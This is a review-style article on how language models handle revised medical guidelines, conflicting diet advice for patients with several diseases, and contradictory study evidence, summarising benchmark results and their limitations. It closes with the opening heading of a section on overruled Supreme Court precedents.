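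Some of the pairs are also less contradictory than the conflict ratio suggests. If a model agrees in one scenario that a doctor "may consider" a treatment and in another that the doctor "should" use it, the model has been imprecise, but few doctors would call that a contradiction. Such changes in intensity make up more than a quarter of the pairs, but they don't explain the overall result, since the highest conflict ratios were for other kinds of change.

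All seven models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. No published study seems to have run the current leading models on the Dartmouth scenarios, but two studies from 2026 test newer models on revisions that medical societies actually made.

### Tests on real revisions

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, matched new editions of guidelines with earlier ones from the same organisation and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about what had changed. For example, a 2021 Spanish guideline didn't formally recommend monitoring instead of surgery for rectal cancer patients whose tumours had apparently disappeared after initial treatment. The 2025 edition advises doctors to offer those patients monitoring.

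Each question named the organisation and the year, and the choices included the current advice, the old advice, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 picked the current advice 70.7% of the time and the old advice 15.1%. GPT-4o picked the current advice 45.0% of the time, but it picked the old advice only 7.6% because it often chose "I don't know".

Accuracy fell gradually as guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues think this is because newer advice appears less often in the training text. Tan and colleagues suggest that a model can do fairly well even on guidelines it has never seen because the research behind them may already have been published when the model was trained.

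A multiple-choice question forces the model to pick one version of a recommendation, so it can't show whether the model would agree with both. Guan and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test with yes-or-no questions about pairs of statements, one from the old guideline and one from the new. For every year from 2000 to 2026, they asked whether the model agreed with each statement according to the latest guideline as of that year, so a model gave 54 answers per pair. The published percentages imply that there were 55 pairs.

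Google's MedGemma-4B answered yes to both statements in every year for 52.7% of the pairs. The figure was 14.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, 5.5% for GPT-4.1 and zero for GPT-5. Some of this difference probably reflects progress, but the criterion is very strict, since a single "no" among the 54 answers excludes a pair. GPT-5's answers changed between years for no apparent reason on 78.2% of the pairs, and it could have endorsed both versions in many of those years. It switched from the old advice to the new at the right time in only two of the 55 pairs (3.6%).

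Models also did badly when a question gave the year of the older edition and asked for its advice. Their accuracy was between a quarter and a little over half of their accuracy on current advice. This matters to anyone who has to judge whether a treatment was proper when the doctor gave it.

One set of search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on current advice from 79.7% to 85.3%, but another lowered it to 76.6%. The 79.7% baseline is higher than the 70.7% in the main test, probably because the main test also reshuffled and relabelled the answer options. In one failure, the model found the correct guideline but also retrieved other documents from the web and answered wrongly. Guan and colleagues attribute this to conflicts among the documents.

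In the other study, *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 revised recommendations from real guidelines. They gave each model the earlier recommendation and relevant passages from the new guideline, both with their years, so it didn't have to find either. They then asked it to write the updated recommendation. GPT-5 judged whether the answer reflected the change, was clinically correct and included every important part of the revision.

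| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Included the whole revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Qwen3-4B combined incompatible parts of the old and new advice, the closest error here to endorsing both, in only 4.5% of its answers. It wrongly kept outdated advice in 5.9%. When told to put the new evidence first, it made these errors in 2.7% and 4.3% of its answers. This task is much easier than the Dartmouth one because the model is told which version is newer. Still, the results suggest that supplying both versions with their dates may work better than Wu and colleagues' approach of supplying only the current text. Nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

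More often, the models followed the new guideline but left out part of it, such as the condition that limits it to certain patients. Telling Qwen3-4B to put the new evidence first did not measurably change how often it included the whole revision. Two physicians checked 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers, found 144 incomplete, and judged 61 of those 144 clinically incorrect. The sample overrepresented some kinds of revision, so these proportions may not hold for the full set. Another limitation is that GPT-5 graded answers against revisions it had extracted and verified itself, although a second model grader found almost the same gap between how often answers reflected a change and how often they included all of it.

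Benchmarks also go out of date. Huang and colleagues tested their retrained model on lung cancer questions from an older benchmark, MedGUIDE, whose answer key they describe as largely outdated. After retraining, the model's score on these questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, while its accuracy on lung cancer cases with current answers rose from 44.8% to 58.4%. GPT-5.4 scored 82.1% against the old key and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.1%, so either those models still give a lot of superseded lung cancer advice or more of the old key is still correct than Huang and colleagues think. The Dartmouth answers date from February 2025, so anyone who runs that benchmark on a new model should first check them against the current HIV and diabetes guidelines.

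## Diets for patients whose diseases call for opposite advice

Even when every guideline is current, a patient with several diseases can get opposite advice. For example, people who are losing weight need extra protein to avoid losing too much muscle, but doctors usually advise people with chronic kidney disease to limit protein. Many patients have both obesity and kidney disease.

KDIGO's international guideline, *Clinical Practice Guideline for the Evaluation and Management of Chronic Kidney Disease* (2024), suggests 0.8 grams of protein per kilogram of body weight a day for adults in the middle and late stages of the disease. It advises adults whose disease is at risk of getting worse to avoid more than 1.3 grams per kilogram. A joint advisory from four US societies, *Nutritional priorities to support GLP‐1 therapy for obesity*, cites proposed targets of 1.2 to 1.6 grams per kilogram during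 active weight loss. A person who weighs 90 kg would eat 72 grams a day under the kidney guideline and 108 to 144 grams under the weight-loss targets.

The higher figure is meant to protect muscle. *Hidden Malnutrition in the GLP-1 Era* cites a review of 47 studies in which people on weight-loss diets lost more muscle if they ate less than 1.0 gram of protein per kilogram of body weight, and did better above 1.3 grams.

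Neither protein target is firm. KDIGO grades its target as a weak recommendation based on low-quality evidence, and tells doctors to consider more protein for older adults who are frail or have lost muscle. The US advisory notes that experts disagree on whether to calculate protein from a patient's actual weight or a lower, adjusted one. According to *The Fat Kidney*, no clinical guideline covered patients with both obesity and kidney disease as of 2023. *Obesity-Related Chronic Kidney Disease* describes the usual workaround of merging a kidney guideline with an obesity one.

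In *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients*, Boyd, Darer and colleagues (2005) imagined a 79-year-old woman with osteoporosis, osteoarthritis, type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and put together the simplest treatment plan that followed all the relevant guidelines. She would have taken 12 medications in 19 doses a day, costing $406 a month, and had 14 other things to do, such as exercising and following a diet.

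Some of the advice for her also conflicted. The osteoporosis guideline recommended weight-bearing exercise, but the diabetes guideline warned that some patients with advanced nerve damage should avoid it. A drug for one disease can also worsen another. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* gives the example of anti-inflammatory painkillers, which she might take for arthritis and which can raise blood pressure.

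Only four of the nine guidelines that Boyd and colleagues reviewed addressed older people with several diseases. *Is ‘too much medicine’ a guideline‐driven phenomenon?* points out that several guidelines now deal with multimorbidity. But Boyd's team also warned against paying doctors according to how closely they follow single-disease guidelines, because good care for a patient with several diseases may mean departing from a guideline. Scoring language models against a single guideline can penalize good advice in the same way. A model that rightly sets aside the weight-loss protein target for a kidney patient would lose a point if the test used only the obesity guideline.

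### From single cases to a designed test

Early tests of chatbots on such patients used one complex case each. For *Is ChatGPT an Effective Tool for Providing Dietary Advice?* (2024), Ponzo, Goitre and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 in November 2023 about a patient with type 2 diabetes, obesity and kidney disease. It recommended lean protein to support the muscles and then advised limiting protein. When the researchers added the stage of the kidney disease, it gave advice for each of the three diseases but did not combine it.

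In *Comparison of the Accuracy, Completeness, Reproducibility, and Consistency of Different AI Chatbots*, Ponzo, Rosato and colleagues (2024) gave ten chatbots the case of a 65-year-old woman with the same three diseases and reduced muscle mass. None reached 50% accuracy. Three, including ChatGPT 4.0, advised both more and less protein in the same answer on one of the three test days.

A single case can't show whether the chatbots struggled because the guidelines conflicted or just because the patient had several diseases. Göz, Dikilitaş and colleagues wrote 76 vignettes, each in Turkish and English, to separate these two explanations (*Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines*, 2026). The vignettes covered type 2 diabetes, chronic kidney disease, high blood pressure, obesity, gout and coeliac disease.

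| Group | Vignettes | Example | Checklist items per vignette | Conflict items per vignette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One disease | 24 | Gout | 6.4 | 0 |
| Two diseases, guidelines agree | 8 | Type 2 diabetes and obesity | 9.2 | 0 |
| Two diseases, guidelines conflict | 32 | Obesity and kidney disease | 12.2 | 1.1 |
| Three diseases | 12 | Type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease | 16.7 | 2.0 |

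The diets conflicted on more than protein. The whole grains and legumes that suit a patient with diabetes contain potassium and phosphorus, which a kidney patient may have to limit. A low-carbohydrate diet with plenty of meat can raise a gout patient's intake of purines, which the body turns into the uric acid that causes gout.

The team tested nine models in October 2026. Five were proprietary: GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other four were open-weight models, whose developers publish their parameters. Two of those four were small models adapted for Turkish. Each model answered every vignette once in each language, giving 1,368 responses. The team asked for daily nutrient targets, a one-day meal plan and an explanation of what needed care, without naming any guideline or mentioning a conflict.

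Each vignette had its own checklist, based on key-feature assessment, a method examiners developed for medical licensing. The examiner marks only the few decisions that determine whether the case goes well, so a fluent answer can't make up for a dangerous omission. Of the 816 items across the 76 checklists, 640 were things the answer had to include, 116 were things it had to avoid, and 60 described how it had to resolve a conflict.

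Items about safety or the main nutrient targets were worth two points, and the rest were worth one. An answer that partly satisfied an item earned half of that item's points. The answer's *weighted coverage* is the share of all available points that it earned. The researchers also calculated a conflict-resolution score, which is the share of conflict items that the answer fully satisfied.

### Scoring one patient

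One vignette describes a 46-year-old woman who weighs 91.5 kg and has obesity and kidney disease. She takes losartan, a blood-pressure drug that can raise potassium. The researchers calculated her targets from an adjusted weight of 66.7 kg. They accepted 0.55 to 0.8 grams of protein per kilogram, or 37 to 53 grams a day. Their target for obesity without kidney disease, 1.0 to 1.5 grams per kilogram, would have given her 67 to 100 grams a day, so no amount of protein meets both targets.

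The paper shows six items from her checklist, each worth two points, and the graders' verdicts on four of them. GPT-6 Luna wrote the answer in English.

| Checklist item | What the answer advised | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Protein of 37–53 g a day | About 50 g | 2 |
| Conflict: kidney protein limit instead of the obesity target, with gradual weight loss and monitoring for malnutrition | About 50 g, no high-protein diets | 2 |
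| Energy of 1,668–1,868 kcal a day, with attention to preventing malnutrition | About 1,500 kcal | 0 |
| Conflict: energy within that range, without rapid weight loss | About 1,500 kcal | 0 |
| Warning about high-potassium foods and supplements, with potassium monitoring | Not shown | Not shown |
| No high-protein diet, protein powder, or potassium or herbal supplements | No high-protein diets or protein powders | Not shown |

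The model earned four of the eight points on the items with published verdicts. Its coverage on the whole checklist was 68%, and it resolved one of the two conflicts, for a conflict-resolution score of 50%. Because of its energy target alone, the model missed two checklist items and failed to resolve the other conflict. Two of the three graders flagged that target as a danger to the patient.

The erroneous 1,500 kcal falls within the range that the study's formula for obesity alone gives for her actual weight, roughly 1,310 to 1,560 kcal. GPT-6 Luna therefore combined the protein advice for kidney disease with the calorie advice for obesity. *Medical Nutritional Therapy for Patients with Chronic Kidney Disease not on Dialysis* explains that this combination is dangerous because eating fewer calories increases the body's need for protein, so a low-protein diet may no longer provide enough.

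Still, the cut-off is a matter of judgement. The same review suggests giving such patients at least the energy they need for their ideal weight, which is about 58 kg for this woman by the study's formula. A diet of 1,500 kcal would be enough at 25 kcal per kilogram (about 1,460 kcal) but too little at 30 kcal per kilogram (about 1,750 kcal).

Neither of her conflict items required the answer to mention that the obesity and kidney guidelines disagree, so an answer could earn full marks by choosing correctly without disclosing the conflict. Disclosure would also matter to a dietitian checking a draft, because it would show where the model had made a choice.

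### Good coverage, weaker conflict resolution

Models are listed in order of their English coverage, with Turkish results after the slash.

| Model | Weighted coverage, English / Turkish | Conflicts fully resolved, English / Turkish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% / 90% | 80% / 83% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% / 92% | 89% / 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87% / 87% | 75% / 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86% / 86% | 64% / 73% |
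| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85% / 85% | 64% / 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% / 83% | 67% / 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% / 44% | 5% / 0% |
| Cosmos-8B (Turkish-adapted) | 39% / 26% | 0% / 0% |
| Trendyol-LLM-7B (Turkish-adapted) | 27% / 26% | 0% / 0% |

The proprietary models covered 81% to 92% of the weighted checklist but fully resolved only 57% to 89% of the conflicts. Part of that difference arises because partial success counts towards coverage but not towards conflict resolution. When Göz and colleagues gave half credit for partial success on both, conflict items were still slightly harder than any other kind. The nine models together averaged 59% on them and 65% on the things an answer had to include.

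Models did far better on what to avoid, at 94%. They are evidently better at leaving bread out of a coeliac patient's meal plan than at deciding how much protein a kidney patient should eat while losing weight.

Coverage was no lower when guidelines conflicted. Across the nine models, English answers averaged 71% for one disease, 71% for conflicting pairs and 72% for three diseases. But coverage could hardly have shown any harm from conflicts, because conflict items account for only about two of the 20 or so points on a conflicting pair's checklist, on average. A model that resolved no conflicts but did everything else perfectly would still score about 89%.

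Conflict items need a separate score. Gemini 3.8 Flash was 5 percentage points behind GPT-6.1 Sol on English coverage but 25 points behind on conflicts. A hospital that compared the two models on coverage alone would miss most of the difference on the decisions that require the most judgement.

The disease pairs whose guidelines agree were meant to show the effect of having two diseases without a conflict. Scores were lower on these pairs than on the conflicting ones, at 66% in English. But there were only eight such vignettes, all involving obesity, and the low scores were concentrated in the obesity items, so these pairs aren't a good enough control to isolate the effect of a conflict.

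Smaller differences between models also deserve caution because only 44 vignettes contained a conflict. The 9-point gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in English amounts to about four patients. The team ran the proprietary models at a low reasoning setting, and they might resolve more conflicts at a higher one. Llama 3.3 70B, which resolved at most two conflicts, dates from 2024, so its results are weak evidence about current models.

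### Safety flags and the language gap

Apart from the checklist, each grader listed any advice that could harm the patient. A response received a safety flag if most of its graders reported at least one critical danger. Across all nine models, 27.8% of English responses and 36.4% of Turkish ones received a flag. The rate was 5% to 8% for the two GPT models and Claude Opus 5.5, and 51% to 67% for Llama 3.3 70B.

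Some of the flagged advice could do immediate harm, such as a metformin dose above the limit for patients with weak kidneys. Other responses were flagged only for a protein or energy target outside the calculated range, which might lead to malnutrition or faster kidney decline over time. Both problems arose mainly with kidney patients, who appeared in 24 of the 76 vignettes but accounted for 97 of the 135 flagged responses from the proprietary models and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

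Turkish responses covered 2 percentage points less of the checklist on average. Coverage was practically equal in the two languages for patients with one disease, but the gap widened by 2.8 points for pairs of diseases with conflicting diets. Göz and colleagues equate this to one missed critical item in about every four Turkish responses. Most of the gout vignettes mistakenly gave different histories in the two languages, but excluding the mismatched cases hardly changed the result.

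The open-weight models accounted for most of the deficit. They covered 3.5 points less in Turkish without a conflict and 6.5 points less with one. The proprietary models did slightly better in Turkish without a conflict and about equally well in both languages with one.

The conflict items explain very little of the extra 2.8-point loss. They carry about a tenth of the points in a conflicting pair, and models fully resolved only 1.5 percentage points fewer of them in Turkish, a difference that could be chance. Most of the extra loss must have come from other advice to the same patients, and the study doesn't establish why. The researchers suggest that recalling facts may carry over to Turkish more easily than combining conflicting recommendations, but then scores should have fallen most on the conflict items.

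### How reliable the grades are

Language models assigned all these scores. Göz and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models favour their own answers, and that a single model grader agrees with dietitians less often than dietitians agree with one another. They therefore used a panel of four models (Mistral Medium, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro), none of which graded answers from its own developer's models. If the panel had no majority on a critical item, another model usually settled it.

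The graders agreed fairly well on checklist items, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79. (Alpha, like kappa, measures agreement beyond chance.) They agreed much less on whether a response deserved a safety flag, with an alpha of 0.33 and unanimous decisions on only 45% of responses. Graders marked a checklist item by looking for a particular piece of advice in the answer, but for the safety flag they each had to decide what counted as dangerous and how serious it was.

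A dietitian also rated 24 responses without knowing which model had written them or what the panel had decided. She agreed with the panel on 271 of 300 checklist items (90%). The panel had flagged all eight responses in which she found dangerous advice, plus a ninth whose problem she considered minor. A majority vote can evidently be more reliable than the individual graders. But with only eight dangerous responses, the panel's true detection rate could be as low as 63%. The flags are reliable enough to distinguish GPT-6.1 Sol from Llama 3.3 70B, but not to rank models a few points apart.

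The 90% agreement figure is also weaker evidence about conflicts than about ordinary advice. Judging by the average number of conflict items per vignette, only about two dozen of the 300 items involved a conflict, and the paper doesn't report agreement on those separately. At least six of the 24 responses came from the three weakest models, whose failures were probably easier to grade.

The answer key is another source of doubt. The same dietitian had approved it before the test, so her agreement with the panel shows only that the graders applied the key much as she would have, and the key itself could still be wrong. She reviewed 53 rules, accepted 49 and corrected four. When two guidelines gave different numbers, any value from one to the other counted as correct. When a guideline left a choice open, she set the value herself. Some rules came from the study rather than any guideline, including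 the obesity protein range and the dehydration warnings for kidney and gout patients who fast during Ramadan.

A second dietitian might have resolved some conflicts differently, and Göz and colleagues acknowledge that other targets could be correct. The conflict scores are best read as how often a model reached the resolution that one dietitian had approved. KDIGO clearly supports the protein limit for the woman with obesity and kidney disease. An older, frail patient with the same diseases would be a harder case, because KDIGO suggests considering more protein for such patients.

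The researchers next want to test whether giving models the relevant guidelines improves their handling of conflicts. Attaching the right guideline worked well for the radiologists in Lille, but in their case a single document contained the answer. A model given both the obesity and kidney guidelines still has to decide which takes priority for this patient. The same problem would arise with drug guidelines for several diseases. For now, the team advises dietitians who use these drafts to check the conflicting recommendations and kidney-related targets first.

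## Answers drawn from medical studies that contradict one another

Guidelines are based on studies, which can also contradict one another. One trial may find that a drug prevents strokes while another finds no effect, perhaps because it enrolled fewer patients or used a lower dose. A guideline panel relies on a systematic review to weigh the conflicting results. A chatbot connected to a medical database may retrieve the studies, or just their abstracts (one-paragraph summaries), and then has to weigh the results itself.

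### Six questions about 1,476 medicines

In *Contradictions in Context* (2025), Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues tested how contradictory abstracts affect a model's answers. They took patient leaflets for 1,476 medicines from the Therapeutic Goods Administration, Australia's medicines regulator. Each leaflet answers the same six questions, on the medicine's purpose, warnings before use, interactions with other medicines, dosage, precautions during treatment and side effects. They treated the leaflet's text as the correct answer to each question.

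The researchers then searched PubMed, a large database of biomedical research, and retrieved about 400,000 abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. For each question they kept up to 20, spread across the years and favouring the most cited papers from each year. The searches found abstracts for only 1,074 of the medicines. Five abstracts went into each prompt, and the team chose them in three different ways:

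- The *most similar* abstracts ranked highest on a score based largely on their similarity to the question.
- The *most contradictory* abstracts conflicted most with the others retrieved for that question.
- The *least contradictory* abstracts conflicted least with the others.

Five models answered from these abstracts alone, with instructions to reply "Insufficient evidence" if the abstracts weren't enough.

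### Scoring contradiction automatically

The team calculated how much each abstract contradicted the others in four steps:

1. A program splits the abstracts into sentences and turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For any two abstracts, it keeps the sentence pairs whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 (identical directions score 1). This removes pairs about unrelated subjects.
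2. A classifier trained on medical text reads each remaining pair and estimates three probabilities: that one sentence supports the other, that neither bears on the other, and that they contradict each other.
3. The two abstracts receive the highest contradiction probability among all their sentence pairs.
4. Each abstract's final score is the average of its results against every other abstract in the pool.

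For abstracts *a* and *b*, with *s* and *t* standing for similar sentences from each, and a pool of *n* abstracts, the formulas are:

*C*(*a*, *b*) = max *P*(*s* contradicts *t*)

score(*a*) = [sum of *C*(*a*, *b*) over every other abstract *b*] / (*n* − 1)

Suppose two abstracts have three similar sentence pairs, with contradiction probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.92. Their score is the highest of these, 0.92, rather than the average, 0.36. Using the highest makes sense because two abstracts may agree on everything except the sentence that gives the result.

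However, one misjudged sentence pair is enough to make two abstracts look contradictory. The classifier scores sentences without their context, so it might find a contradiction when one abstract reports that a drug worked in adults and the other that it failed in children. Longer abstracts also have more sentence pairs, which creates more chances for a high score.

The scores look too high. By the paper's count, 56% of the abstracts averaged 0.6 or more against the rest of their pool, but it seems unlikely that the typical abstract contradicts most other research on the same question. The paper doesn't compare the scores with doctors' judgements. It reports that high scores became more common after 2000 and attributes this to the growth of research and the overturning of old consensus, but longer abstracts would produce the same pattern.

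### The reported 18.2% fall

Javadi and colleagues measured answer quality mainly with ROUGE-1, which scores from 0 to 1 how many single words an answer shares with the reference text. They report that scores fell by an average of 18.2% when the most contradictory abstracts replaced the most similar ones, but the drop in their results table is smaller.

| Model | Most similar | Least contradictory | Most contradictory |
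|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.163 | 0.140 | 0.131 |
| Med-LLaMA3 8B | 0.156 | 0.137 | 0.134 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.154 | 0.151 | 0.148 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.114 | 0.100 | 0.098 |
| Gemma 3 (0.27B) | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.060 |
| Average | 0.1306 | 0.1184 | 0.1142 |

The average fell from 0.1306 to 0.1142, a drop of 12.6%. The mean of the models' individual percentage drops is 12.2%. Only Mixtral fell by more than 18.2%.

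Even 12% overstates the effect of contradiction. The team chose the most similar abstracts for their relevance to the question but ignored relevance when choosing the other two sets. Answers could therefore have worsened just because the abstracts were less relevant. The similarity ranking also favoured recent papers. The paper calls this part of the score "temporal diversity", but the formula gives the oldest abstract 0 and the newest almost 1.

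Comparing the most contradictory abstracts with the least contradictory ones avoids most of this problem. Between those two groups, the score falls from 0.1184 to 0.1142, or 3.5% (3.8% if each model's percentage fall is averaged). About three-quarters of the original drop therefore occurred even with the least contradictory abstracts. All five models did slightly worse with more contradiction, so there may be a small real effect, but the paper gives no confidence intervals.

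Word overlap with a leaflet is also a poor measure of whether an answer is medically correct. "Take with alcohol" and "do not take with alcohol" share most of their words, while a correct answer in technical language may share few words with a leaflet written for patients. A model that replied "Insufficient evidence" because its abstracts conflicted would have scored close to zero, though that may have been the best reply. The models were also small, from 0.27 to 46.7 billion parameters. The experiment is therefore weak evidence either way on whether contradiction does much harm.

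### When one of two documents is wrong

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) measured correctness directly, using 920 pairs of documents. Each pair gave opposite answers to a yes-or-no health question, such as whether coffee can help people lose weight. Scientific evidence determined the right answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the eight models.

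| Documents in the prompt | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 80.2% | 77.9% |
| Correct one only | 97.5% | 95.5% | 70.0% |
| Incorrect one only | 64.5% | 42.3% | 37.8% |
| Correct, then incorrect | 94.5% | 83.3% | 59.6% |
| Incorrect, then correct | 81.1% | 78.8% | 54.4% |

The small Llama model scored around 20 percentage points lower with contradictory documents than with none. GPT-4o scored higher with them than without them, whichever order the documents came in. Contradictory documents may therefore not harm larger models the way they harm small ones, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

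More worryingly, swapping the two documents lowered GPT-4o's score by 13 points, although their order contains no medical information. A search tool that ranks a bad page first could cause the same error.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because always answering "no" would have been right in 73.5% of cases. One document in each pair was also wrong, so the test measured how well models resist misinformation. Questions on which two sound trials disagree are harder, and a yes-or-no format doesn't let a model disclose the disagreement.

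### The same studies that Cochrane reviewers read

Cochrane, an international non-profit, publishes systematic reviews that many doctors treat as the best available summary of the evidence. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave 24 models the studies behind 100 of these reviews to see whether the models reached the same conclusions.

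The MedEvidence benchmark has 284 questions about whether an outcome, such as the rate of strokes, is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. A model could also answer "insufficient data" if no study had measured the outcome properly, or "uncertain effect" if the reviewers had analysed the studies but couldn't draw a conclusion. Annotators supplied the full text of a study when its licence allowed and the abstract otherwise. They kept a question only if studies carrying at least 75% of the weight in the review's analysis reported usable numbers.

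DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the review on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 matched it on 60.4%. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study pointed to the review's answer, and 41% of the time when none did. A review can reach a conclusion that none of its studies supports alone, for instance when each trial is too small to detect an effect that appears in the combined results.

The comparison between 92% and 41% is partly circular, however. The researchers decided whether a study pointed to the review's answer by asking DeepSeek V3 to answer the question from that study alone. When a question had only one study, they were therefore sorting questions by whether DeepSeek V3 answered them correctly and then measuring how often it did.

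The reviewers' own ratings of how certain the evidence was are a better guide, because they don't depend on a model. Accuracy rose steadily with those ratings. It was lowest on questions whose correct answer was "uncertain effect", which models rarely chose and often confused with "no difference". The distinction matters to patients because "no difference" means that the cheaper or gentler treatment is probably just as good, while "uncertain effect" means that nobody knows whether it is.

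One such question compared daily testing at school with ten days of isolation at home for pupils who had been in contact with a COVID-19 case. The only study found similar rates of symptomatic infection. The Cochrane reviewers rated the effect on infections uncertain because the confidence interval was wide and many staff test results were missing. DeepSeek V3 had the full text but answered "no difference", citing the figure for symptomatic infections when the question asked about all infections. All 24 models got this question wrong.

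They also all failed on a question where two trials gave mixed results on whether surgical drains prevent lymphocysts, which are pockets of trapped lymph fluid. The reviewers had pooled the two trials and found no significant difference. DeepSeek V3 described the disagreement accurately and answered "uncertain effect", but it hadn't done the calculation that would resolve the conflict.

Polzak and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to record each study's design, population and grade of evidence before answering. It helped the weakest models but lowered DeepSeek V3's score by nearly 20%. Mo and colleagues, who built their invented trials from MedEvidence, found a possible reason why models so rarely express uncertainty. In the open model OLMo-3-7B, adding trial reports to the prompt cut the probability of "uncertain" to almost zero before the model had generated any text, whether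 the treatment was real or absurd.

Conflict between studies explains only part of the low scores, since no model reached 60% even on questions with a single study. Some of the failures were probably unavoidable. Only 114 of the 329 studies came with full text, and a model given only an abstract can't account for missing data that the abstract doesn't mention.

*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) made the task fairer in this respect. It used 81 meta-analyses (reviews that combine study results statistically) and kept only those whose conclusions a model had judged possible to infer from the abstracts. Seven models wrote their own conclusions, and the best scored 3.17 out of 5 for agreement with the published ones. When the researchers reversed the findings in every abstract, scores fell to about 1 because the models summarised the false findings as if they were true.

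Several papers may also report the same trial. Three papers from one trial and one from a conflicting trial can look like a three-to-one majority, when the trials are split one to one. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models give repeated reports too much weight. One of its prompts tells the model to group reports by trial before weighing them.

### Answering from memory

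A chatbot without a search tool has to remember both the evidence and its quality. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) used GPT-4o to turn about 8,500 Cochrane abstracts into questions with the answers "yes", "no" or "no evidence". GPT-5 answered 67.8% correctly without seeing any source.

GPT-5 was much worse at recognising gaps in the evidence. When it answered "no evidence", it was right only 30% of the time, and it missed 63% of the cases where that was the correct answer. The answer key also contains errors. A manual check of 100 questions found 86% fully consistent with the abstracts.

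Wang and Chen also asked whether each review had reported a discrepancy between randomised trials and observational studies. GPT-5's F1 score for finding these discrepancies was 0.13. (F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of claimed cases that are real, and 1 is perfect.) The model hadn't been given the abstracts, so the score shows that it hadn't memorised which bodies of evidence conflict. It might have detected the conflicts if it had been given the abstracts.

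The researchers then retested GPT-5 on a sample of 500 questions it had answered wrongly. It got 79% right when the prompt included the review's own abstract, 23% with three other abstracts from PubMed, and 10% with random abstracts, which is within the normal variation between runs. The model has to draw its own conclusion from ordinary abstracts, whereas a Cochrane abstract states one that experts have already reached.

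The paper uses the 23% to estimate an overall accuracy of 75.2% with PubMed retrieval (67.8% plus 23% of the remaining 32.2%). This assumes that retrieved abstracts never turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the true figure is probably lower.

### Current models on the open web

In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with current models and a harder task. Their benchmark, SciConBench, had grown to 9,214 questions from Cochrane reviews by October 2026. The model must find the studies on the web itself and write a one-paragraph conclusion. Filters block Cochrane's pages and anything published after the review, so the model can't copy the answer.

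A program splits the model's conclusion and the reviewers' conclusion into single facts. Precision is the share of the model's facts that the review supports, reduced if any contradict it. Recall is the share of the reviewers' facts that the model's conclusion covers. The latest results cover 185 reviews published between July 2025 and September 2026, and these are four of the seven models tested:

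| Model | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

The best earlier system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had reached an F1 of 0.337 on a different set of reviews, so there has been some progress. The Cochrane authors' own conclusions scored 0.95 when the researchers submitted them as answers.

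A model can have low precision even if most of what it wrote was true, because a true statement counts against it when the review doesn't mention it. Contradictions are more informative, though the published rates come from older models. Between 45% and 84% of those models' conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review.

That range depends heavily on how long the conclusions are. GPT-5.1 packed about 53 facts into each one. With the filters on, only 4.5% of its facts contradicted the review, but they were spread across 81% of its conclusions. Some of the contradictions are debatable, since two doctors who labelled a sample of facts by hand agreed on only 69% of them. Still, one wrong fact can matter a great deal if it reverses the reported effect of a treatment, and Jung and colleagues found that models often made this error.

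Better search alone probably won't fix this. The researchers read 20 model logs and found synthesis errors in 18, such as presenting "very uncertain" evidence as firm or inventing the size of an effect. Only six showed problems with finding or choosing sources. The prompt had explicitly asked for any conflicts and weaknesses in the evidence.

The task was easier for commercial tools because the researchers couldn't block their access to the reviews. OpenEvidence, a search tool that many US clinicians use, did best with an F1 of 0.522, and 3% of its facts contradicted the review. But 51% of its conclusions and 56% of those from Google's AI Overview contained at least one contradiction. A doctor whose question already has a recent Cochrane review would do better to read the review, or at least paste its abstract into the prompt.

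## Supreme Court precedents that have been overruled

When the US Supreme Court overrules one of its own precedents, the new opinion settles which decision stands. A language model with that opinion in its prompt only has to find the right passage, rather than weigh conflicting evidence as it would with contradictory medical trials. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested five models on this task in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, and the best one named the overruled case about three-quarters of the time.

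### 236 overrulings, three questions

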